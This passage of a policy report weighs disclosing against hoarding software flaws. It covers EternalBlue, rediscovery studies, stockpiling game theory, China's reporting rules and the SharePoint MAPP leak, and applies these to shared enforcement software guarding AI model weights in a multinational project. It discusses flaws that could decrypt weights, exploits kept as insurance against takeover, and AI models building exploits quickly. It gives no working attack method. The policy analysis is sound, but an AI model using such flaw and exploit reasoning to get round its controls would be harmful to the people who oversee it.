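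AI also changes the value of a secret flaw. Ofonagoro (2026) points out in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that faster discovery could reduce the number of exploits available to governments. If others are likely to find a flaw within months, a yearly review comes too late. But an agency with a shrinking stock may be more reluctant to disclose the flaws it has left.

The government's main response so far has been defensive. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in consultation with the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, among others. The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle, and companies take part voluntarily. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven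 Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws found with AI, checks them, removes duplicates, and passes them to vendors through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for disclosure.

In its launch statement, the White House (2026) promised patching at a speed and scale "never seen before". Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. The group disclose.io, which promotes vulnerability disclosure, argued in *Policy Pulse* (2026) that the order sets no route for disclosing what the models find, and that it normalises early notice to the government but not to defenders.

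The order also leaves unclear how the clearinghouse fits with the equities process. The clearinghouse is supposed to discover vulnerabilities as well as collect them, but the order does not specify whether it must send its own discoveries to vendors or may send them to the review board first. Britain's exemption for outside reports addresses part of this problem. A similar American promise covering everything in Gold Eagle would probably make companies more willing to take part.

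Another part of the order matters more for a shared AI project. AI developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, and the developers can attach conditions on use. Still, if a similar arrangement applied in a multinational project, the host country's agencies could search the shared code for flaws with a better tool than anyone else had for up to a month.

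### The charter applied to a miscounted signature

Suppose an American agency discovers that in rare circumstances the shared software counts five founders' signatures as six and decrypts the weights. The flaw is new and the project's engineers don't know about it, so it goes to the review board.

| Question under the charter | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much do users rely on the product's security? | Disclosure | The founders depend on the count to keep the weights locked |
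| How severe could the damage be? | Disclosure | Nobody can recall a copied model |
| How likely are others to find the flaw? | Disclosure | Every founder has the source code and AI tools to search it |
| Would a patch reach the vulnerable machines? | Disclosure, if the founders sign promptly | There are few data centres, but a founder could delay its signature |
| How widely do people use the product? | Retention | Only the project runs it |
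| What does an attacker need? | Retention | Five founders would have to act together |
| How useful is the flaw for operations? | Retention | It removes the need for a sixth founder's consent |
| Would disclosure reveal methods? | Retention | The report could show how well American tools analyse code |

A fair reading should favor disclosure, because the damage would be permanent and the other founders are well placed to find the flaw themselves. Several of the answers that favor keeping the flaw secret also look worse from abroad. Washington counts the need for five signatures as a safeguard, but Tokyo and Berlin do not, because the Five Eyes founders could supply all five. The charter even allows for this, since "restricting" a flaw can include sharing it with selected partners.

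The question about foreign relations has the perverse effect of favoring secrecy more each time the board decides to retain a flaw. In the first week, the United States can report the flaw and get credit for it. After three annual reviews, reporting it means either admitting to three years of silence or lying about the date. A board that weighs this diplomatic harm honestly will therefore find it harder each year to change its mind.

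Nobody on the board represents the other founders. The State Department can warn that an ally would be angry, but the board would weigh that anger as a harm to the United States. If a rival stole the weights because of the flaw, the board would consider South Korean or Canadian losses only as far as they affected American interests. It could follow every step of its procedure and still betray the partners who had shared their code. The British process has the same limit, since it is meant to reach the best outcome for the United Kingdom.

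The exceptions also cause problems. If the founding treaty made the source code confidential, lawyers could argue that the treaty fell under the exception for foreign agreements that restrict disclosure. The treaty would need to state that confidentiality never prevents a member from reporting a flaw to the project. An agency that found a loophole in the agreed rules might also not have to submit it, because the software would be working as designed.

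### A joint board can only weigh what it is shown

The founders could set up a joint equities board and give each founder a vote, including Japan and Germany, which have no seat on the US board. This would also fit the call, excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), for disclosure to become a coordinated international effort.

The finder has to describe a flaw before the board can weigh it, which reveals it to every founder with a delegate on the board. This mostly removes the choice between disclosing the flaw and retaining it, because a flaw known to all nine governments gives none of them an advantage over the others. They might agree to keep it secret for use against outsiders who had copied the software, but they would be leaving their own machines open to one another.

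The board could still decide how many engineers see the details before a patch is ready, whether to pause the system in the meantime, and when to tell outside companies that use the same code. It could also have a small technical staff receive reports first, so that nine delegations did not all learn how to exploit a flaw on the day someone reported it. These decisions about when and how to disclose a flaw would be better made jointly than by whichever state found it.

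A joint board cannot make a state hand over a flaw that nobody else knows it has. The American board also relies on agencies to report the flaws they hold, but the President can order them to do so, read their files and dismiss their directors. A joint board would have no such power over a founder's intelligence service. It also could not use the methods a government uses on companies, such as the legal duty to report flaws that China imposes.

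Ian Levy, then technical director of Britain's NCSC, made a related point in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. If the NCSC were separate from the intelligence community, Levy argued, the spies would keep looking for vulnerabilities, but the NCSC would be much less likely to see them. Levy was defending his employer's arrangements, but the argument seems right. It applies more strongly to a board of nine countries, which would be further from the people who find flaws and so would be likely to see fewer of them.

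A treaty could still impose a duty to report. Hoarding sometimes comes to light through a leak, a defector or traces of an exploit in the logs, and a clear duty would make exposure more damaging for the state. If the founders punished late reports severely, a state that had already kept a flaw secret for a year would have a strong reason to keep hiding it, so an amnesty for late reporting might bring in more reports. The duty would also have to cover access that a state buys without technical details, or governments would buy access that way, as the FBI did with the iPhone.

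### The case for keeping the flaw

The usual argument for keeping a flaw secret is that it can be used against enemies. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes Rob Joyce, the White House official who introduced the charter, defending the retention of some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". If a hostile state stole the enforcement software and ran it in its own data centres, a secret flaw might be the only way to see what it was doing there.

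Within the project, the best argument for keeping a flaw secret is still that it can insure a small founding state against an American takeover. A state that reports a secret way to stop the chips loses that insurance.

An example with invented numbers shows when it makes sense for a state to keep a flaw secret. Suppose a small founder puts the chance of a takeover at 10%, and using the exploit to stop one would save it a loss of 100. The exploit is then worth 10 to that founder. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that someone hostile finds the same flaw and uses it, causing each founder a loss of 20. The founder holding the flaw has an expected loss of 6, so it keeps the flaw secret. The expected loss to all nine founders is 54, and a purely national process would leave out most of that.

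But if the exploit would save all eight smaller founders from a takeover, the insurance is worth 80 to them, which is more than 54. On those numbers, hoarding benefits the hoarder's partners, as long as the hoarder would act on their behalf.

The result depends heavily on how likely the exploit is to work when it is needed. If the chance is only one in two, the exploit's value drops to 5 for the holder and 40 for the eight, and disclosure is better by both measures. The real chance may be even lower, because a routine update could remove the flaw by accident, and the holder can't test the exploit on the real system without risking discovery. The United States, as host, could also replace the software after a takeover.

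A second argument for retention resembles Britain's exception for disclosures that would leave users less secure. Some flaws, such as those in the silicon or in a baseline ruleset that nobody can revoke, have no quick repair. Reporting one to nine governments could create eight new potential attackers without producing a patch. Even then, the founders could restrict what the affected chips do or rely on physical power switches, but only if they know about the flaw.

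A secret exploit also deters nobody, because the country it targets doesn't know it exists. The openly shared shut-off switches in Forethought's draft could deter a takeover. A founder that trusted its own switch would have much less reason to keep a flaw in reserve, as long as the switch didn't run on the same software.

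## EternalBlue and how long a secret flaw stays secret

A hoarded flaw is most useful to its holder while nobody else knows about it. The best-known case of a government losing such a secret is EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Anyone who had it could run code on an unpatched computer without the user clicking on anything. That made it well suited to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

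### How the NSA's exploit reached everyone else

The Shadow Brokers announced in August 2016 that they had the NSA's tools, and in January 2017 they advertised a set of Windows tools for sale. In February Microsoft postponed its monthly security updates without giving a detailed reason. On 14 March it released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue used. It did not say who had found the flaw, though it usually does. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download. The WannaCry worm followed on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June.

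Most of what is known about the NSA's part comes from the press. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. In 2019 former employees told the New York Times that the NSA had never seriously considered warning Microsoft before it learned of the theft. The agency did not confirm either account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote two days after WannaCry struck that the exploit came from the NSA. The government has not disclosed whether its review board ever considered the flaw, and no one has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

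WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital and other health trusts, and the government later estimated that it cost the health service £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide loss ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion.

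NotPetya, which the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military, did more damage. It first spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then moved across company networks, partly by using EternalBlue. The shipping company Maersk reported losses of $250–300 million and FedEx about $400 million. The usual figure for total damage, $10 billion, is a White House estimate that Wired reported in 2018.

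Microsoft's patch had been out for 59 days when WannaCry struck and 105 days when NotPetya did. The National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, although the health service's IT body had told them to install the patch. Microsoft released no free patch for some very old versions until WannaCry was already spreading. Patching was less effective against NotPetya, which stole passwords and used them to get into machines that had the patch.

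If the press accounts are right, the NSA's warning did a lot of good, because without it the Shadow Brokers would have published the exploit before a patch existed. But the agency gave the warning because it knew about the theft. It might never have known if a rival had quietly found the same flaw. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that hackers widely linked to China had been using versions of NSA-linked tools since March 2016, months before the first leak. One of those tools exploited a closely related flaw that the same Microsoft update fixed. Symantec thought the hackers might have reconstructed the tools after observing an attack, so using an exploit can also reveal it to others.

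Shared enforcement software would run in a small number of data centres, and expiring firmware could force their owners to install a patch. The slow installation that helped WannaCry spread would be less of a problem. But no member of a joint project could write and release a patch alone, as Microsoft could.

### Two attempts to measure rediscovery

Rediscovery is the independent discovery of a flaw that someone else already knows about. Two studies tried to measure it in 2017, when people still did most of the searching for flaws, with help from fairly simple automated tools.

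Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained the records of a working exploit stockpile for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The stockpile belonged to an anonymous research group. Governments used the group's products, and some of its members had worked for governments. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and left out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. Analysts noted when the group had found each flaw, then spent 30 to 45 minutes searching databases and mailing lists to see whether it had become public.

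In the median year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the stockpile. The median was below 1% over 90 days, and the total was about 40% over the full 14 years. Ablon and Bogart of RAND used the 127 exploits with complete dates to estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, but that a quarter become public within about 18 months. No type of flaw lasted reliably longer than the others.

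These results don't fit together well. If exploits last 6.9 years on average and the risk of disclosure is the same every year, about 13% should become public each year, more than twice the headline rate of 5.7%. Part of the gap may come from using the median year, which ignores how bad the worst years were. The two calculations also covered different subsets of the exploits. The 5.7% figure is probably too favourable to hoarding, even for the period it describes.

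In the second study, *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used the bug records of four open-source projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a separate party also reported it before the patch came out. Nearly all the flaws were of high or critical severity.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
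| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The first version of the study, published three months earlier, gave a rate of 15% to 20% a year. Herr and colleagues lowered it after finding that many of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's own testing system or from one person reporting the same bug twice. People still quote the 15% figure, which remains a reasonable middle value because the revised rate for Android is higher.

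The two studies' results differ mainly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws that a skilled team had found in secret were later disclosed publicly by others. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two people reported the same bug, and many of those people were probably looking in the same places with the same tools. Most of RAND's exploits were for closed-source products, while all four projects in the other study were open source. Herr and colleagues also object that RAND's dataset is small and that nobody can check the result because the data are secret.

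Their own method also has a gap, because counting stops when the patch comes out. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, but nobody knows how many more would have followed if the flaws had stayed open for years, as hoarded flaws do. Some records are also incomplete. OpenSSL's records credit only one of the two teams that found Heartbleed within days of each other.

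Neither study could measure how often a rival agency has found the same flaw and said nothing, which is what a hoarding government most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this point about the RAND report. The Shadow Brokers' leak provides a tiny sample of real government secrets. Herr and colleagues note that someone had already found and patched one of its five serious flaws, but they warn against reading much into that 20%. People who sell exploits may know more. One of them, Logan Brown of Exodus, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average exploit lasted about a year and none lasted more than three.

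### What the rates mean over several years

If the chance of rediscovery is r each year, the chance that a flaw is still exclusive after t years is (1 − r)^t. The 50% rate in the last row of the table is assumed rather than measured, and is included to show the effect of very fast searching.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Still exclusive after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
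| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 84% | 75% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, revised) | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, first version) | 85% | 61% | 44% |
| 50% (illustration) | 50% | 13% | 3% |

At RAND's rediscovery rate, a flaw held for five years, as the NSA reportedly held EternalBlue, has a three in four chance of staying secret. If the rate were 50% a year, the chance would be about one in thirty.

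The table leaves out theft. If there is also a 5% chance each year that someone steals the exploit, the chance of keeping it exclusive for three years falls from 84% to 72% at RAND's rate of rediscovery. The NSA lost EternalBlue through theft, which a low rediscovery rate does not prevent.

A joint project would also have more dedicated searchers than most commercial products. Suppose each of the other eight founders in Forethought's draft had a 5.7% chance per year of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that none of them would find it in three years would be 0.943 to the power of 24, or 24%. Real searches would overlap, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be much lower if the holder had found the flaw with an AI model that the others also use. The holder would often not know it had lost its advantage, because a founder that found the same flaw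 might also keep it secret.

### The pace of discovery in 2026

AI has since changed how people search for vulnerabilities, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) describes the change as measurable in both discovery and exploitation. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had found would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. The gap may partly reflect researchers' choice of targets, since Google says they often point their AI agents at critical systems.

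Attackers have sped up too. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that attackers exploited 141 different flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They used an average of about 11 zero-days a month, up from eight in 2025, although the number jumped to 22 in August. Exploitation of flaws that already had a patch rose faster, from two or three a month to about seven. Google suspects that attackers are using AI to work backwards from patches to the flaws they fix. In one case an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups joined in within a week. By comparison, WannaCry came four weeks after EternalBlue became public.

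Building an exploit has also become faster and cheaper. The developers in RAND's data needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) cites a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model produced eight exploits from known flaws within hours, for well under $20,000. It also cites an average of 243 days for organisations to install patches. At that pace, most would still have been exposed when NotPetya struck.

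In May 2026 Google identified the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. A criminal group had planned to use it on a large scale. Google also found state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia using AI to look for vulnerabilities.

None of these figures is a rediscovery rate, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 studies with AI doing the searching. But the 2017 rates allow a rough estimate. If twice as much searching doubles each secret flaw's risk of rediscovery, the chance that nobody else finds a given flaw within three years falls from 84% to 70% at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, and from 61% to 38% at the 15% rate. Raising the yearly chance of rediscovery to 50% would take about twelve times as much searching starting from RAND's rate, or about four times as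 much starting from 15%.

Disclosures have doubled, but that doesn't prove the risk has doubled for every flaw. Much of the increase comes from a few vendors, including the router maker Totolink, and we can infer little from router bugs about how many people are examining any other program. Google also says that public data undercount the flaws AI has found. Still, it seems clear that the risk is rising, and in autumn 2026 several finders reported the same flaws in the programming language PHP. The 2017 rates are best treated as a lower limit for any software that people search heavily with AI.

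### Can a hoard refill itself?

If AI exposes a government's secret flaws sooner, it can also help the government find new ones faster. If an agency finds ten usable flaws a year and each stays secret for five years on average, its hoard will settle at about 50. If AI lets the agency find 50 a year but cuts their average life to one year, the hoard will still be about 50, and the flaws will be newer on average. On this view, AI makes each flaw less valuable but leaves the agency as well armed as before.

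That argument works well for Windows and other large products that change constantly, because they have far more flaws than anyone has found. It is weaker for a small program that rarely changes. If the code that counts signatures has ten flaws, none are left to find after the tenth discovery, and only an update can add more. Members could keep this critical code short, search it thoroughly for flaws with AI before using it, and change it as rarely as possible. The rest of the system, such as the software that classifies workloads, would be larger, and people would probably keep finding new flaws in it.

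The member with the strongest AI model could also find flaws that the others cannot. For those flaws, the rediscovery rate would stay near zero until the others had a comparable model, and could then jump. If the others were six months behind, the leader would have about six months to use what it found. That gives it a reason to act quickly, which may be more dangerous than hoarding the flaws for later use. Healey expects most countries to depend on a few American or Chinese companies for AI-based cyber defence, so in Forethought's project the United States would probably have the advantage. The founders could reduce that advantage by jointly running the strongest available model on the shared code and giving everyone the results at the same time.

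### A game in which both states stockpile

Even a state that expects a flaw to leak may keep it secret, because it doesn't know what its rival will do. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) shows why with a game between two rival states that use the same commercial software. One state finds a flaw and can either stockpile it or disclose it to the vendor, who repairs it immediately for everyone. If it stockpiles the flaw, the other state may find it too and face the same choice. Neither state knows whether it was first.

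If either state discloses the flaw, both get a payoff of 0. If only one state holds the flaw, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. If both hold it, these effects cancel out. Whenever the flaw stays open, both states also lose d, the harm from criminals and others who might use it. In the basic game, p measures the first state's skill. Evenly matched states each have a one-in-two chance of finding the flaw first. If one finds it first, the other has a one-in-two chance of finding it too.

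Take evenly matched states and let d be 0.2. If a state stockpiles and its rival always discloses, the state gains only when it finds the flaw first and its rival never does. That happens a quarter of the time and is worth 0.8, for an average of 0.2. The other averages follow in the same way:

| Average payoff to the state | Rival stockpiles | Rival discloses |
|---|---|---|
| State stockpiles | −0.2 | 0.2 |
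| State discloses | −0.3 | 0 |

Each state does better by stockpiling, whatever its rival does, so both end up with −0.2 when they could have had 0. If d is more than one third, mutual stockpiling is no longer stable and one state will disclose. When the states are unevenly matched, this tends to be the weaker one. Mutual disclosure is stable only if d reaches 1, the full value of the weapon. Below that, a state that knows its rival always discloses can hoard safely, because at worst the rival finds the flaw and has it repaired.

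In a second game, the states can attack using the flaws they find, and if both have the same flaw, the faster one wins. Evenly matched states both choose to attack. A state that can attack faster than its rival also chooses to attack, no matter how weak its technical skills are.

Moore and colleagues also modeled the chance of rediscovery, r, as independent of the states' skill. They found that states stockpile less as r rises. For evenly matched states, their equations imply that mutual stockpiling stops being stable once d exceeds (1 − r)/(1 + r). The table below applies this threshold to the earlier three-year figures, treating r as the chance that the rival finds the flaw within three years. The last column shows what a state gains by hoarding a flaw it has found if its rival is honest and d is 0.2.

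| Yearly rediscovery rate | Chance of rediscovery within 3 years | Harm at which mutual stockpiling breaks down | Gain from hoarding against an honest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 16% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 15% | 39% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 50% (illustration) | 88% | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Faster rediscovery never eliminates the temptation to hoard, but it greatly reduces the penalty needed to deter hoarding. If one hoarder in five is caught under a treaty, the penalty must be worth more than 3.4 at RAND's rediscovery rate, but only more than 0.5 at the assumed 50%. AI search could therefore make a duty to report flaws easier to enforce, as long as both states can search about equally well.

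### What changes when the software binds both states

In the game, a state cannot repair its own machines and still use the flaw against its rival. That assumption is only roughly true of commercial software, since a government might quietly fix the flaw on its own networks. With shared enforcement software, attestation would reveal a private patch, so a hoarder would have to leave its own machines exposed unless the flaw also let it fake the attestation report.

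Immediate repair is a less realistic assumption. Moore and colleagues admit that real patches take time, and in a joint project the rival could exploit the reported flaw or veto its repair. Disclosure might then leave the honest state with a payoff below 0, which would strengthen the case for hoarding. A pause that starts as soon as a report arrives would help, provided the flaw does not let someone bypass the pause.

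The payoffs would change as well. Ordinary criminals are less of a threat to software that runs in a few guarded buildings, so that part of d would be small. But a stolen model or a broken agreement could harm both states far more than ransomware does. If both states secretly hold the same exploit, both can ignore the rules. Neither then gets the protection it joined the project for, and each may still believe that the agreement restrains the other.

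Moore and colleagues model a single flaw and two states. Members of a joint project would meet repeatedly, and could use later decisions to punish a state caught hoarding. With more than two members, flaws would also be harder to keep secret, because any one member could report them. A founder that had no use for exploits and always reported the flaws it found would limit everyone else's hoard.

The weakness of this safeguard is that the states most willing to disclose flaws may rarely find any, as Moore and colleagues say of their own result. Good search tools would help the project most if they went to members such as the Netherlands or New Zealand, which have less reason than the United States to keep a flaw secret for their own use.

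## Compulsory reporting in China and Microsoft's early-warning programme

A treaty could oblige states that find flaws to report them, but the recipients would learn of each flaw before a repair exists, and some of them may prefer to exploit it. China has run a compulsory scheme since 2021, and the European Union began a narrower one in September 2026. Microsoft voluntarily tells security companies about flaws in its software before it patches them, and in 2025 it suspected that one of the companies had leaked this information.

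### China's two-day rule

In July 2021, China's industry ministry (MIIT), police ministry and internet regulator jointly issued the rules, which took effect that September. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, by the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021), a company that learns of a flaw in its own hardware or software must report it to MIIT's online platform within two days. It must also repair the flaw promptly and help its users protect themselves. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, then about $77,000.

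Accounts differ on who else has to report. According to Duan and Xie, network operators must repair the flaws they find, and the rules only encourage outside researchers to tell the product's maker and the government. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* says the two-day deadline also applies to network operators, and USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), written for the US Congress, includes researchers as well. MIIT seems to read the rules broadly. In December 2021 it suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for failing to report a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program that Alibaba did not own.

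The rules also bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they first assess the risk with the maker and go through the two ministries. Researchers may not publish tools for exploiting flaws or exaggerate the danger, and during major national events they need the police ministry's permission to publish flaws. Western researchers also usually wait for a patch, but the Chinese rules include an unusual ban on giving an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Once a researcher tells the maker, the maker has two days to report the flaw to the government.

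### Where a Chinese report can travel

*Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), traces where the reports go next. The rules require MIIT to share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs its own vulnerability database and passes the data to partners, who are supposed to use it to protect their customers. The partners include Topsec, a military contractor, and the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. A report filed under a product-safety rule can therefore reach an intelligence agency after being passed on twice.

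This is good evidence of access but weaker evidence of use. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can log in to MIIT's platform, so Cary and Del Rosso relied on the rules, membership lists and a public help page. They could not find out how quickly reports are passed on or which partners can read them in full. When they asked CNCERT/CC for comment, it referred them to its press-release website.

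The best evidence that state security uses reported flaws predates the rules and concerns a separate database run by the ministry itself. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that this database was slow to publish serious flaws, and concluded that the ministry was probably giving them to its hackers first. The ministry later removed the historical data from the website. By 2023 the database had 151 partner companies, each of which had to submit a quota of flaws every year. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the quotas total at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Nobody outside China knows how many the companies actually submit.

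Leaked files suggest that hacking competitions are another route. In one chat, described by Insurance Journal (2025), employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, mentioned a request to the police ministry for zero-days that contestants had found at a Chinese competition. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the new rules a likely cause, although it had less than a year of data. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* now credits the rules with helping China to keep what is likely one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. These assessments are consistent, but none traces a particular flaw from a compulsory report to an attack.

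Compulsory reporting may also have reduced the flow of information to the people who fix flaws. CNCERT/CC's database used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants, but it published ten in 2022. One foreign manufacturer said it was submitting its own flaws to MIIT, getting no reports of other people's findings in return, and hearing much less from Chinese researchers than before. This is only one company's account, but it is consistent with the drop in publications.

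Cary and Del Rosso advise the United States not to copy the Chinese system, though they accept that it would have a significant advantage over the American approach if security companies can read the reports, because those companies could watch for attacks before a patch exists. They cite a figure of nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019, which leaves a government little time to make use of a report, and they warn that a central store would attract foreign spies. The nine-day argument is weaker for a joint AI project, where several governments would have to approve every patch and could pause the system while they waited.

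### SharePoint in July 2025

Chinese companies must obey their own government, which can fine them. Microsoft's early-warning programme, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), is closer to a joint project, because Microsoft shares secrets with organisations in rival states and can bind them only by contract. MAPP gives security companies around the world details of flaws before the patches come out, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day.

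In May 2025 a researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel won $100,000 at a hacking contest in Berlin for breaking into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The attack combined two flaws to get past the login and run code on the server. It worked only on servers that customers ran themselves, not on Microsoft's cloud version.

The date on which the contest's organiser reported one of the two flaws comes from Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Microsoft SharePoint ToolPane Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025). The MAPP dates come from Dustin Childs, the organiser's head of threat awareness, and appear in InnovationAus' *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attacks, and Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets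 Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) covers the emergency update.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 May | The contest's organiser reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| 24 June | Microsoft sends MAPP members a first notice |
| 3 July | It sends a second notice |
| 7 July | It sends a third notice, and the first known attacks begin |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch, which attackers later get around |
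| 18 July | One group starts using the flaws to spread ransomware |
| 20 July | Microsoft releases an emergency update |

Microsoft blamed two groups that it links to the Chinese state and a third that it believes, with moderate confidence, is based in China. According to The American Bazaar, Beijing denied involvement. Claims Journal reported in *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) that more than 400 organisations were breached, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

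According to SC Media UK's *Microsoft SharePoint Compromise Pinned on Potential Leak*, Childs suspected a leak from MAPP because the first notice goes out two weeks before a patch and the attacks began within those two weeks. The security company Check Point separately dated the first attempts to 7 July, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*, so the date does not depend on Microsoft's word.

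But the timing is weaker evidence of a MAPP leak than it seems. Microsoft knew about the flaw for 40 days before it released the patch, and MAPP members knew for the last 14 of them. An unrelated group that had found the flaw and was equally likely to start attacking on any of those 40 days would have had a 35% chance of starting in the MAPP period. The attackers also used the same pair of flaws as the contest winner, which makes independent discovery less likely but fits a leak from anyone who knew about the winning attack. ProPublica found that engineers in China had helped to maintain SharePoint, which is another possible route for a leak, though nobody has shown that they passed anything on.

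A leak would also explain only the early attacks. A Reuters timeline in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025) shows that the mass break-ins came more than a week after the first patch, which had not fully fixed the flaw. By then anyone could study the patch, and researchers had posted evidence of a working attack. Most of the 400 victims might have been hacked even if every MAPP member had kept the flaw secret.

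Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details but has not published the result. It proved an earlier MAPP leak in 2012, when it expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPtech for breaking its confidentiality agreement (Microsoft, *MAPP Update*, 2012).

### Restricting access by country

In July 2025, Microsoft limited access to the programme for members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesman said in Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*. Those members no longer get proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, reported that they get only general written descriptions. Microsoft did not accuse any company or name those affected.

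A rule based on national law can be applied without proof of a leak, and it recognises that an honest company may have no choice. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) counted 19 Chinese members of MAPP, 12 of which were also partners of the state security ministry's database and so had to supply it with flaws every year. They could easily have met this quota by passing on Microsoft's notices, though there is no public evidence that any of them did. The researcher Mei Danowski told The Wire China that it had been reasonable for Microsoft to choose large, established Chinese security companies if they were not under sanctions.

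Microsoft's wording applies to China less clearly than it appears to. On Duan and Xie's narrow reading, a Chinese security company must report flaws in its own products, not in Microsoft's. The Alibaba case and the quotas are better reasons for concern than the text of the 2021 rules. Read literally, Microsoft's wording would now also cover the European Union, because companies there must report some flaws to public authorities.

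Withholding the demonstration code also protects less now that attackers can build exploits within hours, as Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* acknowledged in November 2026. If an AI model can build an exploit from a short description, how early the warning comes matters more than how much detail it contains.

### The European duty to report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, is designed to limit what the authorities learn. Under Article 14, which has applied since 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report a flaw only if they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. They have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice describing the flaw and the attack in general terms. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents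 that affect their products.

Each report goes through a shared platform to a national computer security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The national team then normally forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold.

In October 2023, while the law was still being negotiated, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that it would give dozens of government agencies access to a live database of unpatched flaws. They said some agencies could use the database for spying, and criminals or foreign states would try to steal it. They wanted manufacturers to report flaws only once a fix existed, and they asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence or surveillance.

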